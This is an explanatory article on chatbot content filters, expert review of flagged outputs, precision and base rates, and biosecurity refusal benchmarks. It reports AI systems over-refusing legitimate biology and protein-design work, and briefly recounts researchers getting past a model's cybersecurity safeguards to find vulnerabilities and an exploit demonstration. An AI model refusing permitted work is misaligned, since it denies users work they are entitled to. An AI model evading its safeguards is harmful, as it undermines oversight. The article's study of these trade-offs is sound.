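# Expert review of flagged outputs as feedback for content filters, and the balance between missed content and false flags

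## The parts of the system and the two kinds of error

A content filter is an automated classifier that scores a piece of text for how likely it is to break a written rule. Companies that run chatbots place filters around the generating model, which writes the answers users see, to stop content such as harassment, help with cyberattacks or instructions for biological weapons. The filter flags an item when its score passes a set value, called the threshold. Software handles most flagged items, and people review a few. When an item concerns virology or software exploits, the reviewer needs to know that subject. The reviewer decides whether the item really breaks the rule, and this verdict can serve as feedback for correcting the filter or another part of the system.

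A filter can err by letting through an item that breaks the rule (missed content, or a false negative) or by flagging an acceptable item (a false flag, or a false positive). Making a given filter stricter reduces missed content but increases false flags.

Flag-and-review began on social media. In *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) describe platforms with far too many posts for people to read and moderators who report burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress. They present automatic detection as a partial relief. Some of the same tools are now used with generative models. For example, Google offers developers the Perspective API, which scores the effect a comment might have on a conversation, as a ready-made filter for a model's inputs and outputs.

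### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a vaccine strain of a virus has stopped growing in the laboratory. The first stage, input handling, is everything that happens to the request before the generating model answers it. A filter may screen the request, software may rewrite it, or a router may send it to a different model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses such a router for sensitive conversations.

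The generating model then writes an answer or refuses. A refusal by the model is a different event from a block by a filter, even if the user cannot tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's refusals in biology separately from the filters, so that the two safeguards do not share weaknesses.

An output filter checks the answer. OpenAI's has two tiers. A fast classifier detects only whether the conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, as the vaccine question plainly does. If so, a slower "safety reasoner", a language model, places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part. A sensitive topic alone does not count as a flag here; an answer is flagged when the reasoner classifies it as high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the generating model's internal activations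 as it writes and can interrupt it partway through.

Checking the answer as well as the request catches more harmful content but also blocks more legitimate content. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter named Jev on 970 prompts, 720 harmful and 250 legitimate. For 79 of them, the filter also checked the answer. This second check stopped 13 answers that would have reached the user, seven harmful and six fine, and raised the number of legitimate prompts that ended in a refusal from 4 to 10.

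What a flag does to the item varies a good deal:

- **Block.** The user gets a stock message in place of the answer.
- **Fallback.** A less capable model answers instead. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company behind the Claude models describes sending flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which knows less that would help an attacker.
- **Rewriting.** The system alters the offending part and releases the rest. Among the actions in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, is masking, which replaces names and email addresses with tags. It works only for sensitive information, since nobody can make a weapons protocol safe by deleting the nouns.
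- **Delayed release.** The system holds the text until a check finishes. The default mode in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* buffers each chunk of an answer until the filter has scanned it. OpenAI's activation classifiers pause the stream only when something looks wrong, and it resumes if a separate check finds nothing harmful.
- **Review afterwards.** The answer goes out, and the flag only leaves a record for someone to look at later.

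Depending on which of these arrangements is used, a false flag can mean a short pause for the user or the loss of the whole answer. Companies also switch between arrangements. For an earlier coding model, OpenAI moved suspicious users to a model that was weaker at cybersecurity. By the time of its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it had stopped doing this and was blocking individual messages on some of its services.

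### From the flag to a verdict

Few flagged items reach a person. Microsoft describes the full process for its cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models. Classifiers first label prompts and answers by type and severity of harm. Another program looks for patterns in a customer's use, such as frequent severe flags or repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. Some of the flagged material then goes to an automated review, usually by another language model. If that review is unavailable or its confidence is too low, a person may review the material and can "confirm or correct" the classification. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

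OpenAI's process is similar, but it also assesses risk by account. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. At Microsoft, human reviewers can open only material that the system has already flagged or tied to a pattern of abuse, so they never see an isolated piece of content that the system missed.

Microsoft's reviewers are authorised employees who follow predefined guidelines. That is probably enough for judging a threat or a slur in a language the reviewer speaks, but the vaccine question requires specialist knowledge. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic gives the further example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. A general moderator sees someone culturing a virus or purifying a toxin, but a specialist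 can tell whether the steps are routine for the stated purpose, whether any are missing or odd, and whether the answer reveals information that is hard to find elsewhere.

In cybersecurity, applying a rule can require this sort of knowledge. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing much ordinary vulnerability research, so anyone applying the rule has to know what other models and tools can do. The expertise needed can also be non-scientific. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe how activists and journalists in the Middle East complained that Facebook's algorithms had mistaken their posts for terrorist propaganda. The company acknowledged that such decisions needed a moderator with "regional and language expertise".

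An expert still can judge only from the text. In penetration testing, a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The transcript may not show either. When it doesn't, an expert can say what the answer would enable but not what this user intends to do with it.

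An expert's verdict can be used to change several parts of the system. It can serve as a training example for the filter or as a reason to move the filter's threshold. If the expert thinks the filter applied a written rule correctly but the rule is wrong, the verdict can be used to revise the rule. It can also change which requests get screened, rewritten or sent elsewhere, or be used to correct the generating model, whose answer may have been too detailed or needlessly evasive. Alternatively, a verdict may affect only the customer's account and not be used to improve the system. Microsoft, for example, does not use the material in its automated reviews to train models. Experts can also contribute without judging items from the live queue. Anthropic consulted specialists inside and outside the company on the rules for its biology filter, and OpenAI had specialists validate the cases on which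 it tests its monitors.

### The two errors in numbers

Suppose a service's generating model produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, and 1,000 of them break the rule. The service's filter catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaks the rule | 900 | 100 (missed content) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 9,990 (false flags) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
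| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures describe this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The **base rate** is the share of all items that break the rule: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter flags: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- The **false-flag rate** is the share of acceptable items that the filter flags: 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%.
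- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that do break the rule: 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

The filter is right about 99% of acceptable outputs, but roughly eleven of every twelve flags are false. For each output that breaks the rule, there are 999 that do not, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of those, or about ten. It has a 90% chance of correctly flagging the one that does. Reading "99% of acceptable items pass" as "99% of flags are correct" is a case of the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980.

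Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a filter that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9% of all outputs, compared with 98.99% for this filter.

The arithmetic has a compact form, which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out for tools that predict violent crime, another rare event. Divide recall by the false-flag rate to get the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the filter is to flag a bad item than an acceptable one. Then:

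precision ÷ (1 − precision) = likelihood ratio × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

In the example the likelihood ratio is 90, and 90 × 0.001 ÷ 0.999 is about 0.09, which gives a precision of about 8%. For half of all flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio has to reach 99 at a base rate of 1%, or 999 at the example's base rate of 0.1%. Better recall alone cannot raise the ratio to 999, because a filter that caught all 1,000 bad outputs and still flagged 1% of the others would have a precision of only 9%. If recall stayed at 90%, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

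Real base rates can be even lower than the example's one in a thousand. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, before any filter acted on them. That leaves about 466 violations per million, less than half the example's rate. Applied to that rule alone, the example's filter would have a precision of about 4%.

Tests of real filters run into the same problem. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial text filter in six categories of harm. If 1% of traffic were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the filter's flags would be correct in the three categories where it made any false flags. If 0.1% were harmful, the formula above gives roughly 2% to 5%. The harmless test texts deliberately resembled harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags. In the other three categories, the filter flagged no harmless English text. But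 each category had only 115 to 118 such texts, so the false-flag rate could still be as high as 3.2%, more than thirty times the 0.09% the example requires. A small test can therefore find no false flags and still provide almost no information about a filter's precision in use.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested language models on randomly chosen social media posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. One model, gemma3, flagged 28.1% with one kind of example in its instructions and 55.1% with another. At the higher rate, at most about one flag in 23 could have been correct, even if the model caught every post the annotators flagged. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% throughout, so the severity of over-flagging varies by model.

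The threshold sets a given filter's balance between the two errors. Lowering it moves items from the "not flagged" column to the "flagged" column in both rows of the table, so recall and the false-flag rate rise together. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how many items reviewers can read. Models used as filters also differ widely in their initial balance, and quoting only the lower of a model's two error rates can make it look better than it is. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

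For that reason, a fair comparison holds one error rate fixed. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Its own filter then caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, compared with 66.1% and 65.7% for the next best models. But on the example's million outputs, a filter with 93.2% recall and a 5% false-flag rate would flag 932 bad outputs and 49,950 acceptable ones, for a precision under 2%.

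## What counts as missed content and what counts as a false flag

Filling in the table of errors above requires knowing which outputs break the rule. On a real service, a person has to decide this for each item, and their decision can depend on what they compare the item with.

Reviewers usually compare an output with a written rule. For Claude Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a collection of rules that divides content into in scope and out of scope. What counts as missed content or a false flag depends on where that line falls, so it can change even if the traffic doesn't. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt many harmless uses. If the old text covered a question about blood tests and the new text exempts it, flagging that question became an error when the text changed.

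A rule describes a harm in advance, but never exactly, so reviewers can also ask whether an item would contribute to the harm, regardless of how the rule is worded. And because companies sometimes make a filter stricter than the rule requires, reviewers can ask whether the filter did what its operator intended.

The wording, the harm and the intended setting usually agree on what counts as a miss, but in a case from June 2026 they did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had meant the filter to block such requests, so by the intended setting this was missed content. But when Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model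 it tried could write the same demonstration. An attacker would have gained almost nothing, so by the standard of harm it was hardly a miss. The wording gives a split answer, because under the categories that Anthropic published soon afterwards, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is low-risk, but Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

Anthropic has an interest in the lenient reading, but outsiders can repeat its comparison with other models. The question mattered because the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report.

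### Four categories and a safety margin

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity filters use. They range from requests that mainly help attackers to requests that mainly help defenders. A "dual use" request could help either.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
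| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

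The third row contains most of the safety margin, which is probably harmless content that Anthropic sets the filter to block. Filters make mistakes, so if the threshold sat exactly where harmful requests begin, some harmful requests would score slightly too low and get through. Anthropic therefore sets the filter so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a safeguard). A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, where an answer does little damage. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

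To the operator, a block inside the margin means the filter is working as set, but to an administrator who wanted to scan her own company's public servers, it is a false flag. Anthropic describes these blocks as deliberate and also calls them false positives. It says that it does not intend the filter to block benign uses at all, and attributes any such blocks to the margin. A blocked debugging request is therefore unintended, but it results from a setting that Anthropic chose.

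When an operator sets a filter to block some harmless requests as a margin, it is sensible to count each of those blocks as a false flag and to note separately that the operator chose to accept them. Otherwise a company could improve its reported false-flag rate by widening the margin, since each newly blocked harmless request would count as a correct flag. Harmless requests that fall within the margin but get through are misses by the filter's setting, but counting them with the harmful misses would overstate how much harmful content the filter lets through.

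The prohibited category has a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software or copying data out of a network, to test their own systems, but it prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. Blocking such a test is correct under both the rule's wording and the intended setting, but it prevents no harm. Some of the boundaries are also very fine. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited, and an analyst's transcript might contain both.

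Other boundaries move over time. Whether a vulnerability search is high-risk depends on what other widely available models can find, so a competitor's new release can shift a request into the low-risk category. Anthropic's scheme for grading jailbreaks illustrates this kind of shift with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. Expert verdicts on vulnerability searches therefore go out of date, even if they were right at the time.

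### The same request from different people

Under the August 2026 rules, Fable 5 still hands dual-use biology, including virology, to a less capable model. A flag on the earlier question about why a vaccine strain has stopped growing is therefore correct as the rules are worded. But if the user works for a vaccine manufacturer, the flag prevents no harm and delays useful work. If the user wants the pathogen for another purpose, flagging the same question may be valuable. Anthropic accepts the delays to legitimate work for now and says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

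Whether a filter should flag a question about captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work on snake venom, depends largely on how much the question asks for. A student who asks how the drug works needs no dangerous information, and Anthropic rewrote its rules partly to allow educational questions. Flagging that question because it mentions venom would be a false flag, whether judged by the rules or by the potential for harm. A question about how to isolate the toxic components is about toxicology, which the rules still cover, even though the drug's developers had to isolate them.

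A search for vulnerabilities raises the same problem as the penetration test described earlier, because a programmer who wants a large codebase checked for flaws may own the code or have stolen it.

Companies deal with this by identifying the user from information outside the text. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only members of trusted access programmes, including people in cybersecurity and the life sciences, can use Mythos 5.1. The same request for help with a penetration test could therefore be missed content if Fable 5.1 answered it and a false flag if Mythos 5.1 blocked it. A reviewer needs both the transcript and the user's level of access to judge the request correctly.

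It can also be unclear whether the reviewer is judging the user's request or all the text the model read. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A scientist may ask for a summary of a folder and be blocked because of one document in it. That block is a false flag if the reviewer judges only her request, but it may not be if the reviewer judges all the text.

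### Four percentages that look alike

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure measures how often the filter triggers, though a reader could easily mistake it for how often the filter is wrong.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 20 of the 20,000 requests break the rule. The filter flags 60 requests across 40 sessions, and every flag leads to a fallback. Twelve of the flags are correct.

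| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of sessions with a fallback | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Share of requests blocked | 60 ÷ 20,000 | 0.3% |
| False-flag rate | 48 ÷ 19,980 | 0.24% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 48 ÷ 60 | 80% |

The last figure is 100% minus the precision. All four figures describe the same filter on the same day, and a company could truthfully publish any of them.

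None of the four depends on the eight rule-breaking requests that the filter missed. Suppose that 200 requests had broken the rule instead of 20, and the filter had flagged the same 60, 12 of them correctly. Every figure in the table would stay the same after rounding, but recall would fall from 60% to 6%. A filter that was switched off would have a block rate of zero, so a low block rate can mean either that few people ask for harmful things or that the filter misses their requests.

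Users can learn something from the share of sessions that they can't learn from the share of requests, because one false flag can affect many later answers. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. If the user switches back, the original message is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again, which adds a second flag without a second disputed request.

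Averages over all sessions also hide differences between subjects. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biochemist would have seen far more fallbacks than a novelist, even though the same 5% figure covered both. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with the safeguards in place, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

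Changes over time can cause the same confusion. Anthropic's August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, but that drop in the number of flags doesn't show what share of the remaining flags are wrong or whether some of the flags that disappeared had been correct. The company's help page names the categories, including biology, in which its "false positive rates" were lowest as of September 2026, but it gives no numbers. The phrase could mean the share of acceptable requests that are flagged (0.24% in the example) or the share of flags that are wrong (80%).

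### Tests with known answers

Measuring both misses and false flags requires a set of test items whose correct treatment is known beforehand. Several groups built such sets for biology in 2026. Most of their tests score what the user receives, so a "refusal" can come from a filter or from the generating model itself.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and a prompt went in only if reviewers reached consensus on it. The prompts form three sets:

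- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the narrow range of topics with the highest risk. Models should refuse these for practically everyone.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers research knowledge with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse the general public but answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, many of them deliberately close to a risky topic. Models should always answer.

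For an ordinary user, a model should refuse 398 prompts and answer 144. The team ran each prompt ten times and counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even a partial one with warnings. Refusal rates on the 398 ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but a model with hardly any safeguards will answer nearly everything. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the dangerous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and those it refused were mostly close to a risky topic.

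SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where the authors work, has since tested newer models. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. It answered far more high-risk prompts than Sonnet 4.6 did, but refused far fewer safe ones.

A company that changes the filter itself, and not just its threshold, can reduce one error without increasing the other. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, while none had in May. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites this as evidence that a developer can improve safety without refusing more legitimate questions.

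A model with a good overall score can still have a large gap in one area. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

A model's rank depends on which other models it is compared with. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of the same 398 prompts and ranked second among 13 models. At least 15 of the models in Marshall and colleagues' larger group scored higher than 64.6%.

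The middle set shows how much the scores depend on who is asking. A model that refuses all 398 prompts and answers the other 144 would behave perfectly for the general public. If it responded the same way to verified researchers, its 149 refusals in the middle set would become false flags, and its false-flag rate would rise from zero to 149 out of 293, or 51%. Marshall and colleagues favour separate access for verified users, but they warn that users can share credentials and that verifying someone's identity does not verify their intentions.

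### When the definition changes the ranking

A model that refuses often may still be bad at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separates how often a model refuses from how well it makes that distinction, using 47 matched triples, or 141 prompts. Each triple sets the same protein-design task for three targets: a harmless human protein, a target from a dangerous pathogen, and a target that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. The team generated the prompts from public databases with templates and assigned risk levels by fixed rules, whereas experts judged each BioTIER prompt individually. The team ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

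The main measure is Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-flag rate. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses dangerous and harmless prompts equally often scores 0, whether it refuses all of them, none of them or half at random. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the prompts in the highest risk level and 3.0% of the harmless ones:

J = 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787

This was the best result, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, at 94.6% of all prompts, and had a J of 0.038. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every prompt in the highest risk level. But Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

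J gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of the false-flag rate. In the earlier example of a million daily outputs, one point of recall is 10 outputs and one point of the false-flag rate is 9,990. A service with rare violations could therefore choose a filter with a high J and still give its reviewers more false flags than they can handle.

A deeper problem is that J depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse. Weidener and colleagues also calculated it with a separate set of 15 prompts that explicitly asked for something harmful and offered no legitimate purpose. This changed the definition of missed content, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922, even though the model and its answers to the harmless prompts were the same. The live table in Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* uses this second version of J, and Nemotron 3 Ultra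 ranks second there despite refusing only 18% of the prompts in the highest risk level of the triples.

The right version depends on whether a model should refuse the riskiest prompts in the triples, which is debatable because those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues say that only independent experts could settle whether refusing them was warranted.

Two benchmarks give opposite labels to nearly the same request about snake venom. RefusalBench puts any protein that the UniProt database labels as a toxin in the highest risk level, where a refusal improves the model's score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes the design of small proteins that bind a cobra toxin among its legitimate tasks, because the work resembles developing an antivenom, and it counts a refusal as turning away legitimate research.

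### Which part of the system refused

Wintermute and colleagues tested agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using files and software tools. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard. The team ran each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it three times per task.

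The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which would give them a negative J. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. The authors think refusals respond to the surface language of a request. That seems likely, but the test is deliberately hard on systems that work this way, because the routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen" and the experts designed the hazardous ones to resist superficial screening. Ordinary requests are probably easier to tell apart.

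In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, most of the refusals came from the providers' filters rather than the models. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks that reached it. If an expert judged all these refusals to be mistakes, about ten in eleven would need to be corrected in the filter, and retraining the model would hardly help. In the paper, co-author Patrick Boyle describes using the leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily frustration for a legitimate user.

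When asked to judge each task instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5–19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%. But in one such set-up GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, so at least part of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to reject any task. Wintermute and colleagues call the result preliminary because the filters had blocked so many tasks that few were left for the models to judge.

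A commercial service doesn't reveal which of its safeguards caused a block. LatchBio, a company that helped build the test, therefore tried six openly available filters on their own. For LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, it gave them 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. Four of the results show the range:

| Filter | Hazardous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
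|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, returns a score and leaves the threshold to the user. Lowering the threshold helps only if harmful items tend to score higher than harmless ones. Here, the hazardous tasks scored lower on average (0.005) than the routine ones (0.072). A randomly chosen hazardous task would score higher than a randomly chosen routine one only about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, so no choice of threshold can fix the problem.

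Some of these failures may not count as missed content. Four of the six filters apply fixed categories, and only one of those four, Llama Guard 4, explicitly lists biological weapons. The other three missed content under a rule they did not have. LatchBio replies that biological weapons are a central concern for AI companies and that any safety filter should cover them. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard also did badly even though LatchBio gave them a written biosecurity policy, so a missing rule cannot be the whole explanation.

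Some flags were correct for the wrong reason. Llama Guard 4's category for weapons of mass destruction came up 34 times on legitimate research and three times on real hazards. Llama Guard 4 caught most of the hazards under "Code Interpreter Abuse", a category about misusing software tools. A simple count treats these as successes. If reviewers only had to say whether an item was harmful, they would confirm the flag and the mistaken reason would go unnoticed. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge tasks, they counted a rejection only if the model's reason matched the human reviewer's.

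### From test prompts to real traffic

The same model can have very different error rates in different tests. GPT-5.5 refused roughly 2% or less of the harmless prompts in BioTIER, 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and 57.9% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything in RefusalBench but less than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. General biology questions, protein design requests and long agent tasks evidently set off different safeguards, and the groups running the tests may also have reached the models through different services. A false-flag rate from one of these tests describes how a system handles a particular kind of request and is not a reliable estimate for all of a company's traffic.

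The tests also contain a far higher share of dangerous material than a real service receives. High-risk prompts make up 73% of BioTIER, and given GPT-5.6 Sol's results, about 99% of refusals on such a set would be correct. If only one prompt in a thousand were high-risk, as in the earlier example, about 6% of refusals would be correct, though the share should be higher on a general service, where most requests have nothing to do with biology.

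BioTIER uses single-message prompts and did not test jailbreaks, languages other than English or long conversations. People who want to cause harm can use all three, so a service may miss more than its score suggests. The scoring may also overstate what a service misses, because it counts answers to dangerous questions without checking whether they were accurate or useful. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on the information a user could get, not as a measure of the harm it would do.

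Requiring consensus on every prompt makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes the cases on which specialists disagree. Such cases are common among the items a service sends to experts, because clear cases seldom need expert review.

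## Choosing the threshold and the share sent to review

A filter's operator decides which scores lead to a block, a review or no action. Plotting recall against the false-flag rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The curve runs from the point where the filter flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. A useful filter's curve lies above the straight line between those points, because bad items tend to score higher than acceptable ones.

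In the earlier example, 1,000 of the day's one million outputs break the rule. Suppose the operator raises the filter's threshold, which lowers recall from 90% to 70% and the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad outputs flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% |

Precision is five times as high, but the filter is no better at telling bad outputs from acceptable ones. The operator has only changed the threshold, which removes 8,991 false flags and 200 correct ones, or about 45 false flags for each extra miss.

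A better filter has a different curve. One with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-flag rate would flag 900 bad outputs and 999 acceptable ones, which removes nine-tenths of the false flags without any extra misses. Better training data can produce this improvement, as can letting the filter read the request together with the answer, but changing the threshold can't. A company that reports fewer flags may have improved its filter or only raised the threshold, and outsiders need figures for both misses and false flags to tell which. The curves of two filters can also cross, and when violations are this rare, the comparison matters most at the far left, where false flags are fewest.

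### What each error costs

Choosing a point on the curve requires some view of how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rule, C_miss the cost of letting a bad item through and C_false the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

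which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the operator should block anything more likely than not to break the rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%, so the operator should block an item that is 98% likely to be harmless.

In the example, 9,191 outputs score between the two thresholds, and 200 of them (about 2.2%) are bad. That share is above 1%, so the lower threshold is better at these costs, even though its precision is only 8%.

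The rule works only if p is a true probability, meaning that about one in a hundred items with a p of 0.01 violates the content policy. Raw filter scores often aren't true probabilities, so the operator first has to calibrate them using items with known labels.

### Review as a third choice

Suppose review costs r per item and the reviewer is always right. Review has a lower expected cost than passing the item when p × C_miss > r, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when (1 − p) × C_false > r. With C_miss at 99, C_false at 1 and r at 0.2, review has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.002 (0.2 ÷ 99) and 0.8 (1 − 0.2). The operator passes items below that range and blocks items above it.

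*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the idea to a 1970 rule by Chow, which lets a classifier decline to decide in exchange for a fixed penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, in which the classifier hands an item over when the expected loss from the best automatic decision exceeds that penalty.

Applied to a day's million outputs, with one false flag as the unit of cost, the policies compare as follows.

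| Policy | Bad outputs missed | Acceptable outputs blocked | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 99,000 |
| Block above the higher threshold | 300 | 999 | 0 | 30,699 |
| Block above the lower threshold | 100 | 9,990 | 0 | 19,890 |
| Block above the higher, review those in between | 100 | 999 | 9,191 | 12,737 |
| Review everything above the lower threshold | 100 | 0 | 10,890 | 12,078 |
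| Review every output | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

Reviewing every flagged output costs least here. Automatic blocking becomes cheaper only when at least 80% of the blocked outputs are bad, and even above the higher threshold only 41% are. Reviewing the unflagged outputs as well would find the last 100 bad ones, but it would cost more than twice as much as having no filter.

These results depend heavily on r, the cost of a review. If r is 0.9 instead of 0.2, review is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.009 and 0.1. If r is above 0.99, review is never worthwhile, because blocking or passing the item without review is always better. An expert's time can easily outweigh the annoyance of one blocked question, so on this arithmetic expert review makes sense mainly when a false flag does serious harm, such as halting a research project, or when the verdict will also improve later decisions.

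The table also assumes that the verdict arrives before the user sees the answer, but few chatbot users will wait for a virologist to review it. A review that comes after the answer has gone out cannot prevent the harm from that answer and can only inform what the service does next. Reviewers' mistakes also make review less useful, which narrows the range in which it is worthwhile.

### Whose costs, and how large

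The value of 99 for C_miss is invented, and people who agree about everything else can disagree about it by orders of magnitude. Raising C_miss to 999 lowers the cut-off to 0.1%, which is the example's base rate. An output would then be exactly at the cut-off if the filter provided no information about it, and any higher C_miss would favour blocking some outputs that are safer than average.

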